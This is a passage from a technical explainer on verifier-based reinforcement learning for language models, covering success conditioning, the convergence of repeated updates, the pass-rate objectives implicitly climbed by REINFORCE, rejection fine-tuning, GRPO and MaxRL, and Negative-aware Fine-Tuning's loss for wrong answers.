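$$\max_\pi\;G(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\sum_s d^+(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s)$$

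where $d^+(s)$ counts visits in successful answers only.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Up to a constant, the objective is the average of the product of $\pi/\pi_0-1$ and $(Q-V)/V$. The constraint prevents the mean square of the first factor from exceeding that of the second. The average product is therefore largest when the two factors are equal, which gives back the formula from Bayes' rule.

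A further result holds at every state separately:

$$\frac{\sum_a\pi_+(a\mid s)Q(s,a)-V(s)}{V(s)}=\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathcal{I}(s)$$

The relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are therefore equal. In the example, choosing between "but" and "so" with the new policy and then continuing with the old one succeeds with probability $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.1=0.52$. This is 108% above the original 0.25, and the chi-squared divergence is $0.45^2/0.25+0.45^2/0.75=1.08$. The actual improvement is at least this large, because the new policy also makes better choices later in the answer.

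The chi-squared limit sharply restricts how much weight the new policy can give to actions the old policy rarely took. Suppose the old policy takes some action once in a million times. If the chi-squared divergence is limited to 1, the new policy can take that action about 0.1% of the time. If the limit of 1 applies instead to the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, the new policy can take it about 9.5% of the time. Dropping actions adds little to the chi-squared divergence, so the new policy can abandon wrong answers completely. TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, doesn't allow this because its constraint requires the new policy to keep some probability on every action the old one could take.

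Russo calls success conditioning a conservative method for this reason. But the budget grows with action-influence, and when a rare action is the only one that succeeds, the budget is large enough for conditioning to take that action every time.

### When conditioning barely helps

Russo's example of failure is a two-armed bandit, a one-off choice between two options that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The original policy picks each option half the time, so its success rate is 0.5.

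Bayes' rule gives the options new probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The success rate becomes $0.495^2+0.505^2=0.50005$. Always picking the better option would give 0.505, so a round of conditioning closes only 1% of the gap. The action-influence is 0.0001, equal to the relative improvement, 0.00005/0.5. Success is very weak evidence of which option the policy picked, so conditioning on it hardly changes the policy.

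This kind of failure is at least easy to notice. Measuring improvement directly requires generating new answers and marking them. Russo proposes measuring the policy change instead, by comparing the old and new models' next-token probabilities along right answers the trainer already has. A small change means little improvement, but the two quantities are equal only under exact conditioning. A fine-tuned network's policy can also change because it has overfitted or learned a new format, and Russo leaves open how useful the measure is in real training.

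### Repeating the update

Russo also left open whether repeated conditioning reaches the best policy or gets stuck. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that it converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the original policy already takes. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero because the update only multiplies existing probabilities.

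For a one-off choice, the policy after $k$ rounds has a simple form:

$$\pi_k(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)^k$$

In the two-armed bandit, every round multiplies the odds of picking the better option by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. The policy picks the better option 90% of the time after 110 rounds, and 99% of the time after 230.

Brun and Sun's general bound for one-off choices depends on $D$, the original probability of the best options, and $E$, the ratio between the best success rate and the next best. The policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best success rate after at most about

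$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\log E}\log\frac{1-D}{D\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

rounds. For the bandit and $\varepsilon=0.001$ this comes to 346 rounds, when 110 are actually enough. The number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so once the better option dominates, another 35 rounds or so halve the remaining gap.

Brun and Sun's guarantee is much weaker for problems with a sequence of moves in which later rewards count for less. The number of rounds is then at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, and in every state the best move is worth at least half the maximum under the original policy. Their formula then gives a $p$ of about 98, which makes the limit too loose to predict anything. They stress that these are worst-case limits and that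 a better analysis may improve them.

Value iteration, a classical algorithm that repeatedly updates a table of state values, needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds on the same problems. But it requires a complete description of the problem, including what every action leads to. Brun and Sun see some benefit in the slower method because it changes the policy gradually and keeps trying all the actions it started with.

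Štrupl and colleagues proved in 2022 that reward-weighted regression, which makes the same update, converges to the best policy. Brun and Sun explain that the proof assumes strictly positive rewards, so it doesn't cover verifiers that give some answers a reward of 0, and that it doesn't bound how long the fast phase of convergence takes to begin.

### One exact step would be enough

For a language model with a deterministic verifier, the hundreds of rounds in the bandit example are misleading. The bandit is slow because each option succeeds about half the time. A finished text, by contrast, always gets the same mark. If the whole answer counts as a single action, its success rate is exactly 1 or 0, and conditioning gives

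$$\pi_+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)}{p}$$

where $p$ is the pass rate. All the probability is now on right answers, so a single exact update brings the pass rate on that question to 1. The action-influence is $(1-p)/p$. At a pass rate of 0.25 it equals 3, the relative improvement from 0.25 to 1, and at a pass rate of one in a thousand it is 999.

The right answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other. If the only two right answers had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, they end up with 0.8 and 0.2, and repeating the update changes nothing. Exact conditioning therefore can't explain why systems such as ReST-EM kept improving over several rounds. They needed more rounds because each round fell well short of the exact update, and because the improved model could answer questions for which it had previously produced no right answers.

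Part of the shortfall comes from finite samples. If a model answers a question correctly one time in a thousand, ReST-EM's 32 samples have about a 3% chance of including a right answer, so most such questions add nothing to the training set. On easier questions, sampling is not much of an obstacle to raising the pass rate, since the model could in principle memorise one right answer and always repeat it.

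Trainers also stop well before the model fits its right answers exactly. In ReST-EM, fine-tuning ends when the reward on a separate set of questions stops improving. Policy gradients with fresh samples change the model even less in each round. Russo proves that REINFORCE, with marks of 0 and 1 and no baseline, is success conditioning with one gradient step before drawing new answers. After more steps, the same answers would be out of date for a policy gradient, but not for success conditioning, whose target is still the original model's successes. Extra training steps often take much less compute than generating and marking new answers, which is a practical argument for the supervised method.

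The remaining obstacle is that the theorems assume the policy can change independently in each state, as though the model were a table with a row for every possible text. A network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so raising the probability of one answer also shifts the probabilities of thousands of others, sometimes for the worse.

Russo gives one result about imperfect training. Let $\Delta$ be the trained model's excess loss, the amount by which its expected loss over a whole right answer exceeds the lowest possible value. For text generation, the trained model's pass rate is within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the pass rate under exact conditioning, which is 100%. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore guarantees a pass rate of at least 90% on a given question. Over a 300-token answer, however, that is less than 0.0001 per token. An excess loss of 0.01 per token would total 3, and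 the bound would then exceed 1 and give no guarantee.

The expectation-maximisation bound is stronger here. When every right answer gets a mark of 1, $\mathcal{L}(\theta,q_t)$ equals $-\Delta$, so the pass rate is at least $e^{-\Delta}$. This lower bound is 98% when the excess loss $\Delta$ is 0.02 and 5% when it is 3.

These figures assume that the text depends only on the model's choices. If the model searches the web or runs unreliable software while it answers, some successes are due to luck. Conditioning copies the model's choices from those runs but can't reproduce the luck, so even an exact update may leave the pass rate below 1.

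### What the first model can already do

Applied literally, Brun and Sun's theorem hardly restricts language models. A standard model gives every token some probability, however small, so it can already produce every right answer unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. In practice, the number of samples is the limit, because a right answer with probability $10^{-9}$ will almost never appear for training to reinforce. This is why researchers measure, before and after training, how often at least one of many samples is right.

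If the pass rate is zero, Bayes' rule divides by zero and the conditioned policy doesn't exist. Russo assumes that success is possible from every state, however unlikely. Brun and Sun remove states from which success is impossible and treat entering one as the end of the attempt, so their method never learns what to do there. In the counting example, a model that has already given 53 as its final answer is in such a state.

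A real network can sometimes get past this limit by generalising. A model that never solves the counting question may solve easier ones that also involve overlapping multiples, and training on those may teach it to subtract the overlap. Its pass rate on the harder question would then rise from almost nothing to a level high enough for training. The theorems don't cover this, because they describe a table with separate rows, where training on one question doesn't affect the others. For the same reason, they guarantee nothing about new questions, which are what trainers usually care about, and a model could fully satisfy them by memorising one right answer to each training question.

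### Errors in the verdict

The theorems concern the probability that an answer is marked 1, whether or not it is right. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes training on accepted answers as a selection process that removes the errors a verifier can detect and keeps the rest. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. At a true pass rate of 25%, exact conditioning on acceptance gives a model whose answers are always accepted but are right only 77% of the time. On a harder question with a true pass rate of 5%, they are right only 34% of the time.

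More rounds help if the verifier's mistakes are random. If any wrong text has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance on each attempt, the share of right answers grows every round, and a second round raises it from 77% to 97%. If the verifier instead accepts the same wrong texts every time, the model is already at a fixed point and more rounds won't improve it.

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) gives experimental evidence that clean verdicts matter in programming. Its experiments kept the training algorithm fixed and changed only the filter, and it attributes the difference in results to the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right.

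Answer keys also accept faulty reasoning that ends in the right number, such as a solution in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) that reaches 45 despite the line 9 × 5 = 50. If a fifth of a model's right answers rest on faulty arguments, exact conditioning keeps that proportion. With an original pass rate of 25%, such answers would rise from 5% of everything the model writes to 20%. The paper addresses this with a stricter verifier that recomputes each step. The theorems also apply to a stricter verifier, but the model then has fewer successes to learn from.

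Russo has a formula for the cost of training on a substitute for the real goal. Let $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ be the action-influence under the substitute and $\mathcal{I}$ the action-influence under the real goal. At any state,

$$\frac{\text{gain from conditioning on the substitute}}{\text{gain from conditioning on the real goal}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}}{\mathcal{I}}}\times\text{correlation}$$

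where both gains are in terms of the real goal, and the correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two criteria. A substitute can therefore beat the real goal if it distinguishes more sharply between good and bad actions and still largely agrees with the goal about which is which.

Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 options that earn scores between 0 and 1. One option reliably scores around 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their scores are erratic and tend to be very high or very low. The substitute counts any score above a pass mark as a success. With a pass mark of 0.8, the reliable option passes about 92% of the time and a typical erratic one about 30%, so conditioning strongly favours the reliable option. With a pass mark of 0.99, the reliable option passes less than 2% of the time and a typical erratic one about 6%, so conditioning favours the erratic options,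 and the average score falls even though the pass rate rises.

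## Proofs that the algorithms pursue related objectives

Because one set of parameters serves every question, the update rule also determines how much each question counts. Davis and Recht proved that REINFORCE, rejection fine-tuning and GRPO differ mainly in this respect. With marks of 0 and 1, all three climb an increasing function of the pass rate, averaged over questions:

$$J_h(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[h\big(p_\theta(x)\big)\right]$$

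Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the pass rate on question $x$. The function $h(p)$ is $p$ for REINFORCE, nearly $\log p$ for rejection fine-tuning and nearly $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ for GRPO.

### The same direction on every question

The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta h(p)=h'(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$$

Every method uses the same gradient $\nabla_\theta p$, the direction that raises a question's pass rate fastest. The slope $h'(p)$ is a number that sets the question's weight in the whole update.

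It may seem odd that one formula covers both methods that ignore wrong answers and methods that penalise them. Suppose a trainer gives every right answer the weight $b$ and every wrong answer the weight $a$. Whatever probability the right answers gain must come from the wrong ones, so the expected update is

$$b\,\nabla_\theta p+a\,\nabla_\theta(1-p)=(b-a)\,\nabla_\theta p$$

and only the gap between the two weights matters. In rejection fine-tuning and GRPO the gap depends on how many of the other sampled answers are right. Davis and Recht average it over that number, which leaves a multiplier that depends only on the pass rate and the group size. The function $h$ is the one with that multiplier as its slope.

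Penalizing wrong answers therefore doesn't change the average direction of an update on a given question, but it can change the update's size and noise. The proof covers only one gradient step on fresh answers. Rejection fine-tuning usually takes many steps on the same batch, so in practice the equivalence is only approximate.

### Why rejection fine-tuning climbs the logarithm

Rejection fine-tuning averages the gradient over the right answers alone. To see what that average estimates, start from the gradient of $\log p$ and write $p$ as the sum of the probabilities of the right answers:

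$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The fraction $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/p$ is the probability of answer $y$ given that the answer is right, which is the success-conditioned policy of the previous section. The sum is therefore an average over right answers:

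$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\middle|\;y\ \text{is right}\right]$$

A trainer can follow this gradient exactly by sampling until a set number of right answers appear and averaging over those. The drawback is that a question with a pass rate of 0.01 takes an average of 100 samples per right answer.

Most trainers draw a fixed number of samples $M$ and skip the question if none is right. That happens with probability $(1-p)^M$, so the expected update is $\left(1-(1-p)^M\right)\nabla_\theta\log p$, and the weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is

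$$\frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}$$

instead of $1/p$. The two are close when the group nearly always contains a right answer and far apart when it seldom does.

### Why GRPO climbs an arcsine

The GRPO result is cleanest in an idealised case, where the true mean and standard deviation of the marks replace the estimates from the group. A mark that equals 1 with probability $p$ has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The function that GRPO climbs needs a slope of one over that standard deviation, and $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ has it:

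$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p=2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Applying the chain rule and then the score-function identity gives

$$\nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt p\right)=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{R(x,y)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

$$=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{R(x,y)-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

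The last step subtracts $p$ as a baseline, which leaves the average unchanged. The fraction that remains is GRPO's advantage.

The arcsine follows from dividing by the standard deviation. Nobody seems to have chosen it deliberately, and Davis and Recht say they aren't sure why it should be a good function to maximize. Dividing by the variance instead yields roughly the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, while a large constant in GRPO's denominator moves the objective back towards plain $p$.

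*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that multiplying GRPO's update by the share of wrong answers in the group amounts to gradient ascent on $\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The slope of this function is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so the update gives little weight to questions the model nearly always gets right. Both papers also start from any smooth function and derive the weights that make the update gradient ascent on it.

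### Which questions each method favours

The table gives the weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ for a hard, a medium and an easy question, assuming groups large enough for the idealised formulas to hold.

| Method | Function of the pass rate | Weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |
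| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10.1 | 2 | 3.3 |

Only the ratios within a row are meaningful, because changing the learning rate would rescale the whole row. Rejection fine-tuning weights the hard question 90 times as heavily as the easy one, GRPO weights it three times as heavily, and REINFORCE weights the two equally. GRPO is the only one of the three that gives an easy question more weight than one of medium difficulty.

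Small groups weaken these preferences. With eight samples per question, the formula for rejection fine-tuning gives weights of 7.7, 2.0 and 1.1, so the hard question counts about seven times as much as the easy one instead of 90 times. Davis and Recht's exact formula for GRPO gives 2.6, 1.9 and 2.3 for the same group size, so it hardly favors the hard question over the easy one. This happens because eight samples from a question with a pass rate of 0.01 include a right answer less than 8% of the time, and reweighting can't extract a signal from the other groups.

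### Expected reward as a first approximation

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, take the logarithm as the right objective and ask how near a trainer can get to it with a fixed number of samples. Their method, MaxRL, rests on a standard series for the logarithm:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ samples are all wrong, or one minus pass@k. Taking gradients turns the series into a sum of pass@k gradients with shrinking coefficients:

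$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

The first term of the series for maximum likelihood is the gradient of pass@1 (the expected reward). On this reading, REINFORCE keeps only that term.

The dropped terms matter most on hard questions. Since $\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k=k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla_\theta p$, the $k$-th term adds $(1-p)^{k-1}$ to the question's weight. At a pass rate of 0.9, the first two terms add up to 1.1, close to the whole series' total of 1.11. At 0.25, the pass rate in the counting example, one term gives 1, eight give 3.6 and the whole series gives 4. At 0.01, eight terms give only 7.7, while the whole series gives 100.

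The estimator is very simple. Draw $N$ answers, count the $K$ right ones, and average the gradient over those:

$$\hat g=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad \hat g=0\ \text{if}\ K=0$$

REINFORCE without a baseline has the same sum but divides by $N$. Averaging over the right answers is also what rejection fine-tuning does, so the weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is the one derived above. Expanding it as a geometric series gives

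$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla_\theta p=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

which is the series for the logarithm cut off after $N$ terms. Extra samples therefore do different things in different methods. In REINFORCE they make the estimate of a fixed objective less noisy. In MaxRL they also bring the objective itself closer to $\log p$. In GRPO they bring it closer to the arcsine, so no number of samples turns GRPO into maximum likelihood.

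This estimator therefore makes the same update as rejection fine-tuning for one step on fresh answers, although it is presented as reinforcement learning. The practical version of MaxRL subtracts the average gradient over all $N$ answers to reduce noise, which gives wrong answers a negative weight. It also skips questions where every answer is wrong, which removes one term of the series, so eight samples give seven terms.

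The next table gives each method's weights on the eight answers in the counting example. It uses Davis and Recht's general update, which divides the weighted sum of gradients by eight for every method, so the weights are all on the same scale.

| Method | Each of the 2 right answers | Each of the 6 wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| REINFORCE, group average as baseline | +0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |
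| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| MaxRL, with its baseline | +3 | −1 | 4 |

The gaps of 1, 2.31 and 4 are the three weights from the earlier table evaluated at a pass rate of 0.25. The two REINFORCE rows have the same gap, and so do the last two rows, although one method in each pair penalises wrong answers such as 53 and the other ignores them.

### The dispute over the logarithm

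Tajwar and colleagues call maximum likelihood "the principled objective" for training on right-or-wrong marks. They argue by analogy with image classifiers, which give some probability to the correct label and which engineers train by maximising the logarithm of that probability. A language model also gives some probability to the correct answer. In their view, trainers maximise expected reward instead only because gradients can't be calculated in the usual way when the model samples text.

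Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to $p$ itself. They also object that $\log p$ cannot naturally be read as a maximum-likelihood estimate unless the question has exactly one correct answer. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If many texts count as correct, none of them is the observed one, and the problem looks more like labelling a photograph for which several labels would be correct.

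Part of this disagreement comes from what each side counts as an answer. Davis and Recht count the whole text, and a great many texts solve the counting problem. Tajwar and colleagues treat only the final result, 47, as observed data and the reasoning as a hidden variable. The probability of 47 is then the total probability of all texts that end in 47, which is the pass rate.

*From Language to Programs* (2017) used this construction before reasoning models existed, to train models that translate a sentence into a program when the training data contain only the program's correct output. If the reward is 1 for the correct output and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on an example equals its marginal likelihood, which is the total probability of all programs that produce that output. Maximizing expected reward and maximizing marginal likelihood then differ only in whether the trainer takes a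 logarithm before averaging over examples.

This answers the objection for mathematics questions with a single final answer. It works less well for programming problems, where a set of tests can accept programs that behave differently on other inputs, or for the mazes with several valid routes in Tajwar and colleagues' own experiments. They treat all acceptable outputs in such cases as equivalent. The datum is then "the verifier accepted this", which the trainer hopes will happen but nobody has observed. One can still compute and maximise $\log p$, but the usual statistical argument for maximum likelihood, that it recovers the process behind the data, doesn't apply because no process produced this datum.

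*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) defends the logarithm with an argument that doesn't depend on calling it a likelihood. Suppose a model cannot yet tell certain questions apart, so it has to answer them all with the same probabilities. The right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. If the model answers A with probability $q$, the average pass rate is $0.7q+0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=1$. The average logarithm, $0.7\log q+0.3\log(1-q)$, is highest at $q=0.7$, so a model trained to maximize it answers A 70% of the time. Fan proves that when there are at least three possible answers, the logarithm is the only function of $p$, apart from rescaling, whose average is always highest at the true proportions. In this example, maximizing GRPO's arcsine, like maximizing $p$ itself, makes the model always answer A.

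Whether matching the true proportions is an advantage depends on how people use the model. With a single attempt per question, the model that always answers A is right 70% of the time, while the model that gives A and B in their true proportions is right only $0.7^2+0.3^2$, or 58%, of the time. With eight attempts and a verifier to pick out correct answers, the first model still solves 70% of the questions and the second solves 98%. The second model also continues to produce B occasionally, so it can learn from those answers if it later finds a way to distinguish the two kinds of question.

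MaxRL has this property only in the limit of many samples. Fan gives an example with five possible answers, right for 65%, 20%, 8%, 5% and 2% of the questions. With groups of eight samples, MaxRL's optimum gives the first two answers probabilities of about 81% and 19%, and the others almost nothing. MaxRL needs groups of 64 to come near the true proportions. Roughly, with groups of $N$, an answer keeps a non-negligible probability only if it is right for more than one in $N-1$ questions.

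Davis and Recht's objection is therefore correct in principle. The logarithm is not the only correct objective for a verifier's marks, and someone who wants the best single answer has a good reason to maximise $p$. But Davis and Recht, who prefer the identity, don't address the consequences that choosing between it and the logarithm has when the model is limited or training is short.

### What a shared optimum leaves open

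If a model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, and training finds the best parameters, the choice of $h$ makes no difference, because every increasing $h$ is highest when all the probability is on right answers. Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard losses for classification, the logistic loss and the hinge loss, which give comparable classifiers when data are plentiful, though neither is best for every task. They add that the practical effect of $h$ is hard to guess once training involves many questions.

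Fan's example shows how the shared optimum fails when the model isn't flexible enough, but limited time matters too. The table shows how long the pass rate on one question takes to climb in a model where a single adjustable number $z$ sets that rate through the logistic curve $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training follows each gradient exactly, without sampling noise, and uses the same learning rate throughout. Times are in arbitrary units.

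| Function climbed | From 1% to 50% | From 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 108 | 108 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 20 | 20 |
| $\log p$ | 5.6 | 103 |

All three runs reach the same final result, but they improve on questions in a different order. A higher learning rate would shorten all the times, but it wouldn't change the ratios within a row, because the same rate applies to every question. Under the logarithm, hard questions reach 50% long before middling ones reach 99%. Under each of the other two functions, hard questions take as long to reach 50% as middling ones take to reach 99%. Stopping partway therefore gives a different model under each function.

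The push on $z$ is the question's weight multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve, $p(1-p)$, which is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. For the three functions, the push is $p(1-p)$, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $1-p$. GRPO's push is therefore largest on questions the model gets right half the time, even though its weights are larger when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The logarithm's push is largest on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. Tajwar and colleagues measured much the same pattern in an image classifier. GRPO's gradients were largest at pass rates near one half, while those of MaxRL and ordinary maximum-likelihood training were largest near zero.

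Favouring hard questions can also do harm. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs two questions that a toy model represents almost identically but that require almost opposite changes to its parameters. The pass rate is about 0.86 on one and 0.10 on the other. Training on pass@10 almost ignores the easy question, because ten attempts at it almost never all fail. A single large training step on pass@10 raises pass@10 but lowers the average pass rate. Any other function that strongly favours hard questions carries a similar risk when questions require conflicting changes.

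For a single very short training step, REINFORCE's objective raises the average pass rate the most, because its gradient is the direction of fastest increase. Any advantage of the logarithmic objective must come from later steps, once the model has begun to answer hard questions correctly on a regular basis. Tajwar and colleagues report such an advantage over long training runs, even on the single-attempt pass rate that REINFORCE maximises directly.

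*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) uses a parameter $\gamma$ to vary the objective continuously. It weights each question by $p^{-\gamma}$, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives expected reward, $\gamma=1$ gives maximum likelihood, and larger values favour hard questions even more. For a group of eight answers, two of them right, the estimator multiplies the average gradient of the right answers by 0.25 at $\gamma=0$, by 1 at $\gamma=1$ and by 3 at $\gamma=2$. If only one answer is right, the multiplier at $\gamma=2$ rises to 4.5, so the largest updates are based on a single right answer.

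Zheng proves that the harm from this noise can be calculated, and that the best $\gamma$ depends on how people will score the model, how easily training can change each question's pass rate, and how much noise the trainer can tolerate. Maximum likelihood is therefore just one setting of $\gamma$, and a higher or lower value might work better. The argument is mathematical, illustrated with stylised curves, and doesn't establish which setting works best for a real language model.

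## Training on wrong answers with a likelihood loss

Supervised learning can easily use right answers, but wrong ones are harder to use because a penalty on their log-probability can push it down without limit. Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), developed by Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem by raising the likelihood of wrong answers under a second distribution, which is constructed so that making a wrong answer more likely there makes it less likely in the model.

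### Splitting the old model in two

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model that wrote the answers and $p$ its pass rate on question $x$. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of its right answers and that of its wrong ones:

$$\pi^+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)}{p},\qquad \pi^-(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,(1-R(x,y))}{1-p}$$

The first is the success-conditioned policy. The old model writes a right answer with probability $p$ and a wrong one otherwise, so

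$$p\,\pi^+(y\mid x)+(1-p)\,\pi^-(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$$

Solving for the wrong-answer part gives $\pi^-=(\pi_{\text{old}}-p\,\pi^+)/(1-p)$. The trainer knows $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and can estimate $p$ from the marks. The only unknown on the right-hand side is $\pi^+$, which is what the model in training should become. Chen and colleagues therefore put that model, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and call the result the implicit negative policy:

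$$\pi_\theta^-(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)-p\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-p}$$

This takes only arithmetic. The trainer stores the old model's probabilities while generating the answers, so it then needs only one model in memory.

Suppose the old model in the counting example, which has a pass rate of 0.25, gives one text ending in 53 a probability of 0.12. Before training, the implicit policy gives that text the same probability. If the model lowers its own probability to 0.04, the implicit probability rises to $(0.12-0.01)/0.75$, or about 0.147. If the model lowers it to zero, the implicit probability reaches its maximum of 0.16. Maximising the implicit probability therefore makes the model less likely to answer 53.

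### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues consider training that maximises the average of $\log\pi_\theta^-$ over only the model's wrong answers. They prove that, with unlimited data and a model able to represent any distribution, the best $\pi_\theta$ is $\pi^+$, which writes only right answers.

The proof starts from the fact that maximum-likelihood training minimises the KL divergence between $\pi^-$ and $\pi_\theta^-$, which is zero only when the two are identical. The same formula links $\pi_\theta^-$ to $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^-$ to $\pi^+$, so if $\pi_\theta^-=\pi^-$ and $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, then $\pi_\theta=\pi^+$. Intuitively, the old model already assigns a probability to every answer, so removing the wrong answers leaves the right ones.

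The first step assumes that $\pi_\theta^-$ is a probability distribution. Its values always add up to one, but some can be negative. Suppose there are only two right texts, each with an old probability of 0.125, and the trained model always writes the first. Every wrong answer then has its highest possible implicit probability, so the loss is at its minimum, even though $\pi^+$ would give each right text a probability of one half. The implicit probability of the first text is $(0.125-0.25)/0.75$, or −0.17. The theorem holds if the trainer rules out negative values, or trains on right answers too, as NFT does. The pass rate reaches 1 with or without these changes.

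Rejection fine-tuning would also reach $\pi^+$ with unlimited data, so the wrong answers don't change the target of training. They can help only when data, training time or the model's capacity is limited. The theorem also requires the exact pass rate, which is hard to estimate from a few answers. A model whose true pass rate is 0.1 or 0.5 could easily get two answers out of eight right.

### From the theorem to a usable loss

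Let $\rho=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since the model wrote it. The loss for one answer is

$$-R\log\rho-(1-R)\log\frac{1-p\rho}{1-p}$$

For a right answer, the loss is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss plus a constant. For a wrong answer, the loss depends on the implicit ratio $(1-p\rho)/(1-p)$. If a wrong answer in the counting example has doubled in probability, this ratio is $(1-0.5)/0.75$, or 0.67. If the answer's probability has quadrupled, the ratio is zero and the loss is infinite. If it has more than quadrupled, the ratio is negative and its logarithm is undefined.

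Training should make wrong answers less likely. But the model uses the same parameters for right and wrong answers, which also share much of their wording, so making right answers more likely can make wrong ones more likely too. The limit, $\rho=1/p$, is lowest on easy questions. At a pass rate of 0.9, a wrong answer reaches it by becoming 11% more likely.

Chen and colleagues therefore train with a modified loss:

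$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{x,y}\omega(x)\sum_t\left[R\log\rho_t+(1-R)\log\max\left(\frac{1-\hat p\,\rho_t}{1-\hat p},\,\epsilon\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio for a single token, $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the group, $\omega(x)$ is a weight for the question and $\epsilon$ is a floor. The trainer skips questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

**Token ratios** keep the numbers manageable. If every token in a 300-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20 times as likely, far past the limit of 4. But in the split of the old model, the pass rate is the correct weight only for whole answers. Partway through an answer, the correct weight is the chance of success from that point, which Russo calls $V(s)$. In the earlier example, this chance started at 0.25, then rose to 0.7 if the next word was "but" or fell to 0.1 if it was "so".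 The practical loss uses 0.25 at every token, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

The floor $\epsilon$ on the implicit ratio keeps the logarithm's argument positive. An ordinary floor would also stop the update wherever it applied, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use a straight-through gradient, which keeps the update and divides it by $\epsilon$ instead of the implicit ratio. Their default is $\epsilon=1$. The implicit ratio starts at 1 and falls as a token becomes more likely, so this floor applies to every wrong token whose probability has risen at all. For those tokens, training in effect replaces $\log u$ with its tangent at $u=1$, the line $u-1$. Lowering $\epsilon$ towards zero brings the loss closer to the plain likelihood, and Chen and colleagues found that this made the results worse.

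**The question weight** sets how much each question counts. The table shows the weights on the eight answers in the counting example at the first step, when all the ratios are 1.

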